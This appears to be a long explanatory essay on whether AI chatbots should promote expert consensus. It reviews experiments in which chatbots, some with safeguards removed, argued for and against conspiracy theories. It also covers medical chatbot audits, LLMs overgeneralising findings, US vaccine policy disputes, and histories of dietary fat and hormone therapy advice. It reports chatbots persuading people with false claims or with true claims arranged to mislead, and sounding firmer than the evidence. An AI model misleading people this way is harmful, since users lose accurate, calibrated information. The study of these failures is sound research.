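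For the first experiment, the researchers removed nearly all safeguards from a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They used the ordinary version in the second. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate claims, and in the fourth, they used newer models from four companies. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
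| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

None of the experiments had a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, but earlier work with the same method found almost no change in such groups. On average, then, GPT-4o was as good at spreading conspiracy theories as at countering them, and its ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. In the first two experiments, participants also thought the chatbot made better arguments and gave them more new information when promoting the theory than when countering it.

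Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, and the chatbot remained about as good at arguing against the theories. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it failed to do so, often because it set out the facts and then ended up arguing the other side. When it did promote the theory, it was still about 64% as effective as the ordinary version. It persuaded people mostly with true statements, chosen and arranged to suggest something untrue, and an automated fact-check rated only 6% of its claims false.

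Checking a chatbot's claims one by one doesn't guarantee that its argument is honest. Even a chatbot arguing for a sound consensus could mislead by omission. It might tell a parent only true things about a vaccine but leave out a rare side effect the parent would have wanted to know about.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. When a second chatbot corrected the falsehoods people had just heard, belief fell to about 6 points below its starting level. Costello and colleagues also asked participants in the fourth experiment to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Arguing against the theory cut the share of people ready to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while arguing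 for it raised that share by less than nine points, whichever model was used.

But the experiments can't show what would happen if the experts were wrong. The fact-check relied on web sources and rated 91% of the theories false. An LLM learns what counts as accurate from much the same published material. If a consensus in that material were mistaken, a chatbot told to use only accurate claims would probably treat it as accurate and argue for it, and the fact-check would probably pass what it wrote. The instruction protects people against claims that experts already know to be false.

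Making a chatbot more persuasive can also make it less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 LLMs on 707 political issues, most of which have no expert consensus, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. A prompt that told them to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told them to be as persuasive as they could. But with a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate under the facts-and-evidence prompt, compared with 78% under the other prompts. In the most persuasive set-ups, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, nearly twice the average.

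The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Among models that had the same training after the initial stage, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. The loss of accuracy came mainly from prompts and extra training that pushed the models to persuade. A health agency that judged its chatbot by how many minds it changed could therefore unintentionally make it less accurate. The agency would have to check accuracy separately and be prepared to accept a chatbot that changed fewer minds.

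### Paid volunteers, stated beliefs and older models

Most of these participants talked to a chatbot because they were paid to complete a survey. The conversations in the British study lasted nine minutes on average, although people could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. But it doesn't show that someone who dislikes vaccines would choose to spend nine minutes at home arguing with a chatbot. The Chinese vaccine trial is more encouraging on this point, because it recruited parents through their daughters' teachers, and the researchers could confirm that 81% of those offered the chatbot used it. But those parents had agreed to take part, and many had questions they wanted answered.

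Nearly all the results are also answers to survey questions. After an argument, participants can usually tell what answer the researchers hope for, and may give it out of politeness. Costello and colleagues doubt that this explains their findings. If participants were simply being polite, they argue, those who heard the case for a conspiracy theory should also have said they would post in its favour, and few did. This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because it is easier to move a slider to please a researcher than to promise to post something embarrassing in public.

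There is even less evidence on behavior. Only the two HPV trials tracked whether parents later vaccinated their children, and their results conflicted. None of the climate or food experiments recorded what people later bought, ate or gave up.

The effects may also shrink as chatbots become familiar. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade in either direction, and people who trusted AI were easier to persuade. Xi and colleagues likewise found smaller changes among people with more experience of AI. Experience might make people more critical, or early adopters might already have been harder to persuade.

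Stronger models have since replaced every model in these experiments, and the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are the most out of date. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved beliefs by 16 to 25 points, compared with 12 or 13 for the ordinary GPT-4o. Some of that difference may be due to different participants, or to the newer models writing about twice as much. Still, most of the figures here are probably too low for today's chatbots.

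The newer models may also differ more in what they will argue for. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of the four newer models, usually argued against it instead, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. The models from the other three companies promoted the theories in at least 88% of conversations, and more than 80% of the supporting claims from Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were false.

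## What counts as an expert consensus, and whether AI reports it correctly

A chatbot that corrects people for disagreeing with experts must correctly identify who the experts are and what they agree on. Surveys of experts don't always settle these questions. Among staff at the French radiation institute who responded to a survey, about a third did not rate the risk from nuclear plants as low, and many of the American scientists who called genetically modified food safe worked in unrelated fields.

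No set percentage separates a consensus from a majority. For the proposal, it matters more whether the experts' agreement is good evidence that the claim is true. Agreement is good evidence if the experts would have been much less likely to agree had the claim been false, and that depends on how they came to agree.

### How an outsider can judge

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two apparent experts who contradict each other. The novice can't settle the matter by checking their evidence, because she lacks the expertise to judge it. Goldman listed five things she can use instead: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to judge the two experts rate them, whether either has an interest in the answer, and how often each has been right before.

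Most of these can mislead her. The better debater may just have had more practice, and some doctors who oppose vaccines have excellent credentials. Goldman thought an expert's past record might be the best guide, because a novice can sometimes check a prediction she could never have made herself. She can't calculate the date of the next solar eclipse, for example, but she can see whether it happens on the day the expert predicted. Risk estimates are harder to check this way. Decades without a leak at the gas depot would prove little.

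Goldman also warned against judging a claim by how many people agree with it. A guru may have thousands of followers who believe whatever he says. They would agree with him even if he were wrong, so their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

### Five experts or one

Suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, so the odds are 1 to 1, and an expert who is right 70% of the time says it is true. She is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, times as likely to say this when the claim is true as when it is false, so the odds rise to about 2.33 to 1, a probability of 70%.

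A second expert with the same record multiplies the odds by 2.33 again if the two work independently, meaning that one's mistakes don't make the other's more likely. If five such experts agree, the odds are 2.33 to the fifth power, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of about 98.6%. But if the other four copied the first, they would have said the same thing whether she was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 70%.

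Most scientists are somewhere in between, since they read one another's papers but also look for faults in them. Suppose a second expert reviews the first one's work, and would endorse it 90% of the time if it were right and 50% if it were wrong. His endorsement multiplies the odds that the work is right by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, which raises the probability from 70% to about 81%. His opinion is still evidence, even though he did not start from scratch, because he might have objected.

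Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between their opinions once the truth is held fixed, which measures how much they tend to make the same mistakes. The group counts as n independent experts when r is 0 and as only one when r is 1. With 100 experts and r = 0.2, the effective number is 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding more experts of the same kind hardly helps, since even 10,000 would count as just under five. Lowering r to 0.05, perhaps by including people who use different methods, would make the original 100 count as about 17.

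The formula is exact for the average of numerical estimates, such as guesses at a death rate. For yes-or-no opinions it is only a rough guide, and it can greatly overstate how many independent opinions a consensus represents. If there is a 20% chance that all 100 experts are repeating one source, and an 80% chance that each judges independently, the correlation is again 0.2. But 100 experts who are each right 70% of the time would almost never all agree if they judged independently. So if they do all agree, they are almost certainly repeating the source, and their agreement counts as one opinion.

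Near-unanimity is not always suspicious. When the evidence on a question is overwhelming, competent researchers will be right far more than 70% of the time, and nearly all of them should agree. An outsider needs a way to distinguish this from agreement that comes from a single source.

### Miller's conditions

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller points out that researchers can agree because they know something, but also because they share a bias or a common enemy. He argues that an outsider should trust a consensus when shared knowledge is the best explanation for it, and gives three conditions under which it is.

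The first, which he calls social calibration, is that the researchers mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence. Otherwise they may only seem to agree. For example, two toxicologists might both call a food colouring "safe" when one means that it causes no cancer in rats and the other means that its benefits outweigh its risks.

The second is that the evidence appears to come from several methods that support the same conclusion. A flaw in one method could mislead everyone who relies on it, but different methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same direction. The third is social diversity, which means that the people who agree should differ in background, politics and employer, so that no single interest explains their agreement. Both conditions make a low r more likely.

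The consensus that the MMR vaccine does not cause autism meets these conditions well. Research groups in several countries have looked for a link in different populations, under health systems with different incentives, and haven't found one. A consensus that rested on one company's trials would meet the conditions much less well, no matter how many doctors accepted it.

Diversity is the easiest of the three to abuse. A company could hire a few scientists to dissent and then announce that researchers from industry don't share the consensus. So it matters why people dissent as well as who they are, and a novice may find their reasons as hard to judge as the original question.

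### Researchers, committees and governments

Even a well-founded consensus among researchers isn't enough to decide what to do. Research can establish whether the rotavirus vaccine prevents severe diarrhoea in babies, but whether every baby should have it also depends on its cost, how many clinic visits it takes and how many hospital admissions a country is willing to accept.

Before 2025, different bodies in the United States handled these questions in sequence, as Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Understanding the Seismic Shift in Maintaining Access to Vaccines in the U.S.* describes. The Food and Drug Administration reviewed the trials and decided whether to license a vaccine. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), a group of outside experts, then advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get it. ACIP considered how well the vaccine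 worked and how safe it was, but also what doctors and the public thought about using it. Its decisions affected which vaccines insurers would pay for.

The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main association of US children's doctors, publishes its own vaccine schedule, and for decades it worked with the CDC to keep their advice consistent. For most of that time, parents therefore got the same advice from the experts and the government.

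The childhood vaccine recommendations of the CDC and the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) diverged under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who has long questioned the safety of many childhood vaccines. In 2025 he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, the CDC's vaccine advisory committee, and appointed others. In January 2026, the CDC reduced the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11, dropping influenza, rotavirus and hepatitis A, among others. Kates and Bell (2026), in *State Recommendations for Routine Childhood Vaccines*, counted 28 states, including Washington, DC, that had announced by 20 January that they would not follow the CDC on at least some childhood vaccines. Most said they would follow the AAP.

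The AAP kept its own schedule largely unchanged, and twelve medical organisations endorsed it, according to epocrates' *AAP releases 2026 pediatric immunization schedule, diverging from CDC guidance* (2026). The AAP and other medical societies were suing the government, and in March a federal judge suspended the January schedule and Kennedy's appointments to ACIP. The judge suspended the appointments because they had probably broken the law on federal advisory committees, according to the American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026). The government appealed.

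In August, Donald Trump signed an executive order that again called for cutting the list to 11 and for splitting the MMR vaccine into separate shots, which aren't available in the United States. KFF's *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026) judged the order unlikely to have an immediate or sweeping effect, partly because courts had blocked similar moves. In September, medical societies published their own recommendations for winter respiratory vaccines because they saw a gap in federal guidance (Landi, *Leading medical groups release flu, COVID vaccine recommendations as CDC guidance lags*, 2026).

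Suppose the mother in Pennsylvania had asked a chatbot in February whether her baby son needed a flu vaccine. The CDC no longer recommended it for every child, but the American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) did, and Pennsylvania was one of the states that had stopped relying on the CDC. A chatbot instructed to follow federal guidance would have changed its answer after a memo in January and had reason to change it back after a court ruling in March. The AAP says the January decision was not based on any new scientific evidence.

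The government's main argument is a comparison with other countries. According to CBS News' *Trump signs order directing CDC to align with assessment*, the health department found that the United States recommends more childhood vaccines than any peer nation. Denmark, which the administration often cites, recommends fewer. But Danish officials can read the same trials as American pediatricians, agree about what each vaccine does, and still recommend fewer, so the comparison doesn't show that American doctors misread the evidence. Agreement about the evidence also doesn't show that every vaccine on the AAP's list should be routine everywhere.

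Part of the dispute is factual. When Trump signed the August order, he suggested that combined vaccines might be "quite lethal". Scientific American's *Trump issues executive order aimed at rewriting childhood vaccine schedule* (2026) points out that overwhelming evidence shows the MMR vaccine to be safe. A chatbot can say plainly that it is safe, whatever the government's position. On whether every child should have a flu vaccine, it would do better to name the organizations that disagree and explain what each is weighing.

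The AAP is a better guide than the CDC's January schedule to what researchers think, but the AAP and the researchers are not the same group. Its members give the vaccines, so a novice following Goldman's advice could reasonably ask about their interests. The organisations that endorsed its schedule represent more than a million clinicians, but those clinicians did not each review the evidence. The endorsing bodies probably relied heavily on the committee that wrote the schedule, so their support may be worth only a few independent opinions. The states' decisions are even weaker evidence, because they closely followed party lines. Studies of the vaccines are much stronger evidence than any number of endorsements.

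Anyone who builds a health chatbot has to choose between these authorities, and a government that runs its own chatbot, as the US government does, can choose in its own favour. Ross reports that when CHIBE's staff asked ChatGPT about the measles vaccine, it cited the CDC's advice that children get two doses. That did no harm, because the AAP also recommends measles vaccination for all children, but citing only one of the two bodies on influenza could have misled a parent.

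### What the audits measured

Goldman's advice about past records applies to chatbots too, and researchers have begun to compile such records. In April 2026, *BMJ Open* published an audit of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. The auditors asked each chatbot ten questions in each of five fields, and two experts per field rated the answers. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that 49.6% of the 250 answers were problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic.

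According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, an answer counted as problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson towards an ineffective treatment or harm when followed without professional guidance. A chatbot could state the consensus correctly and still give a problematic answer by leaving out a warning, so the finding does not mean that chatbots misreport the consensus half the time.

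The auditors also wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation. That is a good way to find weaknesses, but we can learn little from it about how often ordinary questions get bad answers, and the auditors acknowledged that it may have exaggerated the problem. Open-ended questions, most of which asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. The other nine came from closed questions, which often had one correct answer matching the scientific consensus.

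The audit is also out of date. The auditors tested the chatbots in February 2025, 14 months before publication, and the companies have since replaced the models with much stronger ones, so the overall rate of 49.6% shouldn't be quoted as a fact about chatbots in December 2026. The pattern across subjects may have changed less. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on nutrition, where the internet is full of confident bad advice and the US government's own dietary guidelines were in dispute in 2026. If that pattern still holds, AI reports consensus best where the consensus is clearest, and an agency that tested its chatbot only on vaccines would overestimate its accuracy.

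More recent evidence on vaccines is encouraging but thin, since CHIBE's informal test covered only one chatbot and one disease.

Other studies have found failures that have little to do with consensus. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial, describes a study in which chatbots left out emergency precautions about miscarriage and suggested that heartburn was probably harmless without considering the patient's history. Heartburn is usually harmless, but the patient asking might be an exception. Researchers quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a similar fault in diagnosis, saying that LLMs "collapse prematurely into single answers" while doctors keep several possibilities open.

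### From "in these patients" to "in people"

An AI can also misreport a consensus by making it sound broader or firmer than it is. Scientists often write generics, which are sentences such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events" that name a whole category without saying how many of its members they cover. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how readers interpret them by showing 18 conclusions from recent psychology and medicine papers to 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Some conclusions were plain generics, some were in the past tense, and some contained a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests".

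Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied and how credible it was. The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, 50 times each. The table shows how each group's ratings of the flat generics differed from laypeople's, in points.

| Group | How widely it applies | How credible it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
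| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

Laypeople interpreted the statements more broadly than the scientists did, and the LLMs interpreted them more broadly still. A chatbot that explains research to the public could therefore widen the gap between what scientists mean and what people understand.

Peters and colleagues also asked people and LLMs which wording would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. Among the people, 64% chose "this study suggests" and only 6% chose the unhedged generic statement. ChatGPT-5 chose the generic statement 52% of the time, and in one response it wrote that hedging can "dilute the message". Like the people, DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests".

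A model that rates a sentence as broad might still summarise the research carefully when a user asks. But Peters and Chin-Yee found in 2025 that LLMs summarising scientific texts replaced qualified claims with generics. The two results are consistent, although newer models may do better.

An expert consensus can lose its qualifications in small steps. Suppose most cardiologists agree that a drug probably cuts heart attacks by about a fifth in men over 50 who already have heart disease, and that the evidence for women is thin. A review article shortens this to "the drug reduces heart attacks in patients with heart disease". A healthy woman of 35 asks a chatbot about the drug, and it tells her that experts agree it reduces heart attacks. A fact-checker would probably pass that sentence, because plenty of published articles say much the same. But the cardiologists' agreement was about older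 men with heart disease, and few of them would say the drug would help her.

LLMs probably learn to overgeneralize partly from scientists' own writing. Peters and colleagues cite studies showing that many researchers use generics even when their samples are too small or unusual to justify them. A summary also has to leave something out, and qualifications are easy to drop because the sentence still reads well without them. Instructing an LLM to persuade would presumably make such omissions more likely.

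A chatbot needs to be calibrated, meaning that how confident it sounds should match how often it is right. It should be firm that the MMR vaccine doesn't cause autism, and tentative about the heart drug in women. Adding "might" to every claim wouldn't achieve this. A chatbot that said the vaccine "might not" cause autism would understate a strong consensus, and a worried parent could reasonably take the hedge as a warning.

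Readers seem to distrust some kinds of cautious wording but not others. In the study by Peters and colleagues, participants found hedged statements less credible than flat ones, and many thought "might" was too vague to be useful. But they found past-tense statements, such as "the drug reduced heart attacks", narrower than the flat version and very slightly more credible. Some worried that the past tense could suggest a treatment had stopped working. A chatbot can avoid suggesting this by saying who was in the trial, which is also what the woman of 35 most needs to know.

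## Dietary fat and hormone therapy: two cases of revised consensus

An AI could report an expert consensus accurately and still mislead people, because the experts might be wrong. For years, doctors and officials in the United States told people to eat less fat of every kind and recommended hormones to older women partly to protect their hearts. Large trials later contradicted both pieces of advice. The most important were from the Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a government-funded research programme that enrolled women aged 50 to 79 in the 1990s. But much of the advice about saturated fat has survived, and the reaction against hormones deterred many women who would have benefited from them.

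### The case for eating less fat

In 1977, the US Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, chaired by George McGovern, set national targets for fat in *Dietary Goals for the United States*. Americans were to cut their fat intake from about 40% of calories to about 30%. Saturated fat, which comes mainly from meat, butter and other animal foods, was to fall from about 16% of calories to 10%. Unsaturated fats, such as those in vegetable oils, would supply the rest of the fat.

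Saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, the argument went, and people with high blood cholesterol have more heart disease, so eating less saturated fat should mean fewer heart attacks. Feeding experiments supported the first claim. For the second, the committee's staff pointed to Framingham, a long-running study of the residents of a Massachusetts town.

There was much less evidence from studies that tested both steps together. The staff cited an experiment in two Finnish hospitals, each of which served a diet low in saturated fat for six years and an ordinary diet for another six. There were 14.4 cases of coronary heart disease per 1,000 man-years on the special diet and 33.0 on the ordinary one. But the researchers assigned the diets to whole hospitals, so other differences between the hospitals or the periods could have affected the result. Osmo Turpeinen, who reported on the study, acknowledged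 that experiments of this kind had been small and flawed, and might not amount to final proof.

The evidence against fat in general was weaker. Fat is high in calories, so the staff expected people who ate less of it to weigh less. An official at the National Cancer Institute also told the committee that breast and colon cancer were more common where people ate more fat, though he added that meat itself might be the cause of colon cancer. Comparisons between countries can't establish the cause, because people in rich countries eat more fat but also have children later and do less physical work.

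In *Evidence from randomised controlled trials did not support the introduction of dietary fat guidelines*, Harcombe, Baker and colleagues (2015) later pooled the six randomised trials that officials could have consulted by 1983. The trials covered 2,467 men. Cholesterol fell further among the men on the special diets, but 370 men died in those groups and 370 in the comparison groups. Harcombe and colleagues point out that no trial had tested the diet governments went on to recommend. The criticism is fair, but the trials couldn't show that the advice was wrong either. Their combined result for deaths from heart disease was compatible with anything from a 22% fall to a 25% rise, and five of the six had enrolled men who were already ill.

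### Dissent in 1977 and 1980

Mark Hegsted, a Harvard nutritionist who advised the committee, expected people to say the case was unproven. At the press conference in January 1977, he answered that the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?" He could identify no risk in eating less meat, fat and sugar, and more fruit, vegetables and cereals. His argument assumed that people who ate less fat would replace it with something at least as healthy.

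Three senators on the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs, led by Charles Percy, warned in a foreword to the second edition that nutrition scientists did not agree. They quoted E. H. Ahrens of Rockefeller University, who called such advice to the public "premature, hence unwise". The American Medical Association thought the evidence inconclusive and the goals potentially harmful. Other eminent scientists supported such advice, and the committee listed 15 expert panels that had made recommendations on fat and heart disease. Percy and his colleagues wanted a notice in bold print next to the goals saying that the value of changing one's diet remained controversial. They reasoned that most people would read only the two pages containing the goals, and few would get through the 869 pages of comments in which the experts disagreed.

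The federal health and agriculture departments issued the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans* in February 1980. Three months later a board of the National Academy of Sciences published *Toward Healthful Diets*, which found no sound basis for telling the public to change its diet to prevent cancer. In 1982 another academy committee reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

GAO's *National Academy of Sciences' Reports on Diet and Health* (1984), prepared at Congress's request, traced much of the disagreement to how much evidence each group wanted before advising the public. The 1980 group thought Americans were generally healthy and wanted proof that a change was safe and effective. The 1982 group thought chronic disease was so serious that officials should act if the evidence pointed one way and nobody had found a risk. Part of this dispute was about values, since it depended on whether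 acting too early would be worse than acting too late. An AI that presented either group's view as the scientific consensus would have hidden that value judgment.

### How the advice became settled

The dispute had largely died down by 1985. The second edition of the guidelines was nearly identical to the first but won wide acceptance, according to HHS and USDA's *History of the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*. One reason was a trial of 3,806 men, published in 1984, in which the drug cholestyramine lowered cholesterol and cut heart attacks and deaths from heart disease by 19%. That December a panel convened by the National Institutes of Health recommended that everyone over the age of two get no more than 30% of their calories from fat. The trial was good evidence that lowering cholesterol helps, but it tested a drug rather than the diet the panel recommended.

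Another reason may be that reviewers cited favourable studies more often than others. *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, a study of which trials later reviews cited, describes selective citation in the literature on diets for heart patients. Reviews that draw on the same favourable trials aren't independent. The American Heart Association first advised heart patients to eat less saturated fat in 1961, before any randomised trial had tested whether this helped them.

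In 1988 the Surgeon General called the science behind the government's dietary advice "even more impressive" than the science on tobacco had been in 1964. Two years later the dietary guidelines included numerical limits for the first time, 30% of calories from total fat and less than 10% from saturated fat.

Americans followed the advice only in that fat became a smaller share of their calories. *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA* cites national surveys in which that share fell from 36.7% to 32.3% for men between the late 1970s and 2000, with a similar fall for women. But people were eating more calories overall, so the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly.

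### The trial of a low-fat diet

The WHI finally tested a low-fat diet in a trial of 48,835 postmenopausal women, reported in *Low-fat dietary pattern and risk of cardiovascular disease* (Howard, Van Horn and colleagues, 2006). The researchers randomly assigned 40% of the women to group sessions that taught them to cut fat to 20% of calories and eat more vegetables, fruit and grains. The rest received printed material. After six years, the share of calories from fat was about eight percentage points lower among women assigned to the sessions than among the others.

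The diet made almost no difference to their rates of heart disease or stroke. Over an average of 8.1 years, 0.63% of the women on the diet developed coronary heart disease each year, compared with 0.65% of the others. The stroke rates were 0.28% and 0.27%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The trial's main purpose was to test whether the diet prevented cancer, and those results were also disappointing. Newswise's *Low Fat Diet Has Little Effect on Reducing Risk of Breast Cancer* also quotes the researchers' conclusion that changing to such a diet in mid to late life can't be expected to reduce colorectal cancer over a similar period.

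These results counted heavily against a general limit on fat, but they provided little evidence about saturated fat. Prentice, Aragaki and colleagues (2017) explain in *Low-fat dietary pattern and cardiovascular disease* that nobody had advised the women to replace saturated fat with unsaturated fat. The women cut down on both, and their LDL cholesterol, the kind most closely linked to heart disease, fell by only 3.55 milligrams per decilitre, or less than 3%. In statin trials, a fall of about 39 milligrams per decilitre has reduced heart attacks and strokes by roughly a fifth. At that rate, the diet should have prevented about 2% of them. The observed reduction was 2%, although a trial of this size can't distinguish that from no effect.

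Prentice and colleagues also divided the women by their health at the start. Among healthy women with normal blood pressure, those on the diet had 30% less coronary heart disease but 46% more strokes caused by a blocked artery. Women who already had cardiovascular disease had more heart disease on the diet. The researchers suspect that differences in later statin use distorted the results for the less healthy women. Basing advice on any of these subgroups would be unwise.

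### What changed in 2015

The expert committee that advised on the 2015 guidelines dropped the limit on total fat. Harvard Magazine's *Dietary guidelines change with respect to fats, cholesterol, meat and sugar* reports that the committee kept the 10% cap on saturated fat and no longer suggested limiting the unsaturated fats in nuts and vegetable oils. The committee also stopped treating cholesterol in food as a concern, which vindicated some of the doubts Percy and his colleagues had raised in 1977.

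In Tufts Now's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans Shouldn’t Place Limits on Total Fat* (2015), the nutrition scientist Dariush Mozaffarian said that limiting total fat brings no benefit and leads to confusion and bad choices. Someone trying to stay under the old 30% limit might give up nuts and olive oil and eat fat-free biscuits made of white flour and sugar. When Hegsted asked "why not?", he hadn't allowed for this kind of substitution.

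The evidence on saturated fat has held up better. Cochrane's *Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat* (2020) pooled 15 trials with about 56,000 participants, most of whom were in the WHI diet trial. Cutting down for at least two years reduced heart attacks, strokes and other cardiovascular events by 17%, the same figure as in the previous edition five years earlier. It had little or no effect on deaths. Among people without heart disease, 56 would have to cut down for about four years for one of them to avoid an event.

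Steen, Klatt and colleagues (2025) reached a seemingly less favourable conclusion. They analysed 17 trials with 66,337 adults, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Reducing Saturated Fat May Reduce Mortality, NFMI, Stroke in High-Risk Individuals* (2026). They found that reducing saturated fat had little or no benefit over five years for people at low risk of heart disease. For people at high risk, they found important reductions in deaths and heart attacks, though the evidence was of low to moderate certainty.

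The two reviews disagree less than it appears. Suppose cutting down reduces everyone's risk of a heart attack or stroke by 17%. For people with a 20% chance of having one in the next five years, the risk would fall to 16.6%, so about one in 30 would avoid one. For people who start with a 2% chance, it would be about one in 300. Whether that is worth giving up butter depends partly on personal preference. Five years is also short compared with a lifetime of eating, and an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre maintained that lower intake benefits the whole population.

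### The 2026 guidelines

The guidelines that the US government released on 7 January 2026 kept the cap on saturated fat at 10% of calories but promoted foods that make the cap hard to meet. Steak, whole milk and butter appear prominently in the new food pyramid. *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030*, an article on The Nutrition Source, the nutrition site of Harvard's public health school, gives an example. For a person eating 2,000 calories a day, the cap allows about 22 grams of saturated fat. The recommended three servings of dairy can contain 17 grams if they are full-fat, and a tablespoon of butter adds another seven, which puts the person over the limit before eating any meat.

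The government also set aside its own experts. A committee of 20 nutrition scientists had spent two years reviewing the evidence, holding public meetings and publishing its methods. Officials rejected 30 of its 56 recommendations and commissioned a different scientific review, according to CSPI, an American consumer group that campaigns on food. The main objection in the new document was that the committee had considered every question through a "health equity lens", meaning with attention to race, culture and income. CSPI counts seven of the new review's nine authors as having ties to beef, pork, dairy or protein companies.

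Two days after the release, the American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* (2026) criticised the departure from the usual process and the mixed messages about butter and beef tallow. It supported the general emphasis on minimally processed food and expressed respect for the society members who had written the replacement review. Some of the critics have a stake in the dispute, since society members also sat on the rejected committee, and Stanford Medicine's *What the 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines Get Right—and Where They Fall Short* refers to the committee's report as "our work". Readers can still check the critics' point about dairy themselves by adding up the grams.

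An AI that followed the guidelines closely could therefore tell one person to limit saturated fat and another to cook with butter. To report what most nutrition researchers think, it would have to recommend replacing saturated fat with unsaturated fat and say that this advice conflicts with the government's pyramid.

### Hormones as protection for the heart

A woman's body makes much less oestrogen after menopause, and many women have hot flashes and night sweats that can last for years. Oestrogen pills relieve these symptoms. In the 1970s, researchers found that oestrogen taken alone can cause cancer in the lining of the womb, so doctors began to combine it with a progestin, a second hormone that prevents this. Later trials contradicted the claim that hormones protect women from heart disease, but none cast doubt on hormones as a treatment for hot flashes.

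In October 1985 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two studies of that claim in one issue. Women in Framingham who took hormones had more cardiovascular disease than those who didn't, but hormone users in the Nurses' Health Study, which followed American nurses for decades, had less heart disease. The nurses' results became more influential as the study grew. Stampfer and colleagues reported in 1991 that, among 48,470 nurses past menopause, those taking oestrogen were little more than half as likely to develop serious heart disease as those who had never taken it.

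The following year the American College of Physicians advised that all women past menopause should consider hormones to prevent disease, and that women with or at high risk of heart disease were likely to benefit. Perrone (2025) reports in *The FDA removes a long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* that more than a quarter of American women took hormones in the 1990s. That figure presumably refers to women of menopausal age. These women and their doctors assumed that the drugs would reduce heart disease and dementia as well as treat symptoms.

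The first large trial to test this was the Heart and Estrogen/progestin Replacement Study (HERS). Hulley and colleagues (1998) randomly gave 2,763 women with heart disease, whose average age was 67, either combined hormones or a placebo. Hormones lowered LDL cholesterol by 11% and raised HDL, the "good" kind, by 10%. Yet after about four years, 172 women on hormones had had a heart attack or died of heart disease, compared with 176 on placebo. The hormone group had more of these events in the first year. Many doctors kept prescribing hormones to healthy women because HERS had studied only women who already had heart disease.

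### The 2002 result

The WHI tested combined hormones in 16,608 women who still had a womb, most of them healthy. The researchers stopped the trial early, in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. The table shows how many women per 10,000 had each outcome in a year, and the difference as a percentage.

| Outcome | Hormones | Placebo | Relative difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coronary heart disease | 37 | 30 | +29% |
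| Stroke | 29 | 21 | +41% |
| Blood clot in the lung | 16 | 8 | +113% |
| Invasive breast cancer | 38 | 30 | +26% |
| Colorectal cancer | 10 | 16 | −37% |
| Hip fracture | 10 | 15 | −34% |

The absolute differences are small, though the relative ones sound alarming. Hormones raised a woman's risk of breast cancer by less than one in a thousand each year, and women on hormones were no more likely to die during the trial. The benefits might outweigh the risks for a woman with severe symptoms, but they did not for a whole population taking the pills to stay healthy. If an AI had persuaded 100,000 more women like those in the trial to take them for a year, the expected result would have been about 70 more cases of heart disease, 80 more strokes, 80 more clots in the lung and 80 more breast cancers, but 60 fewer colorectal cancers and 50 fewer hip fractures.

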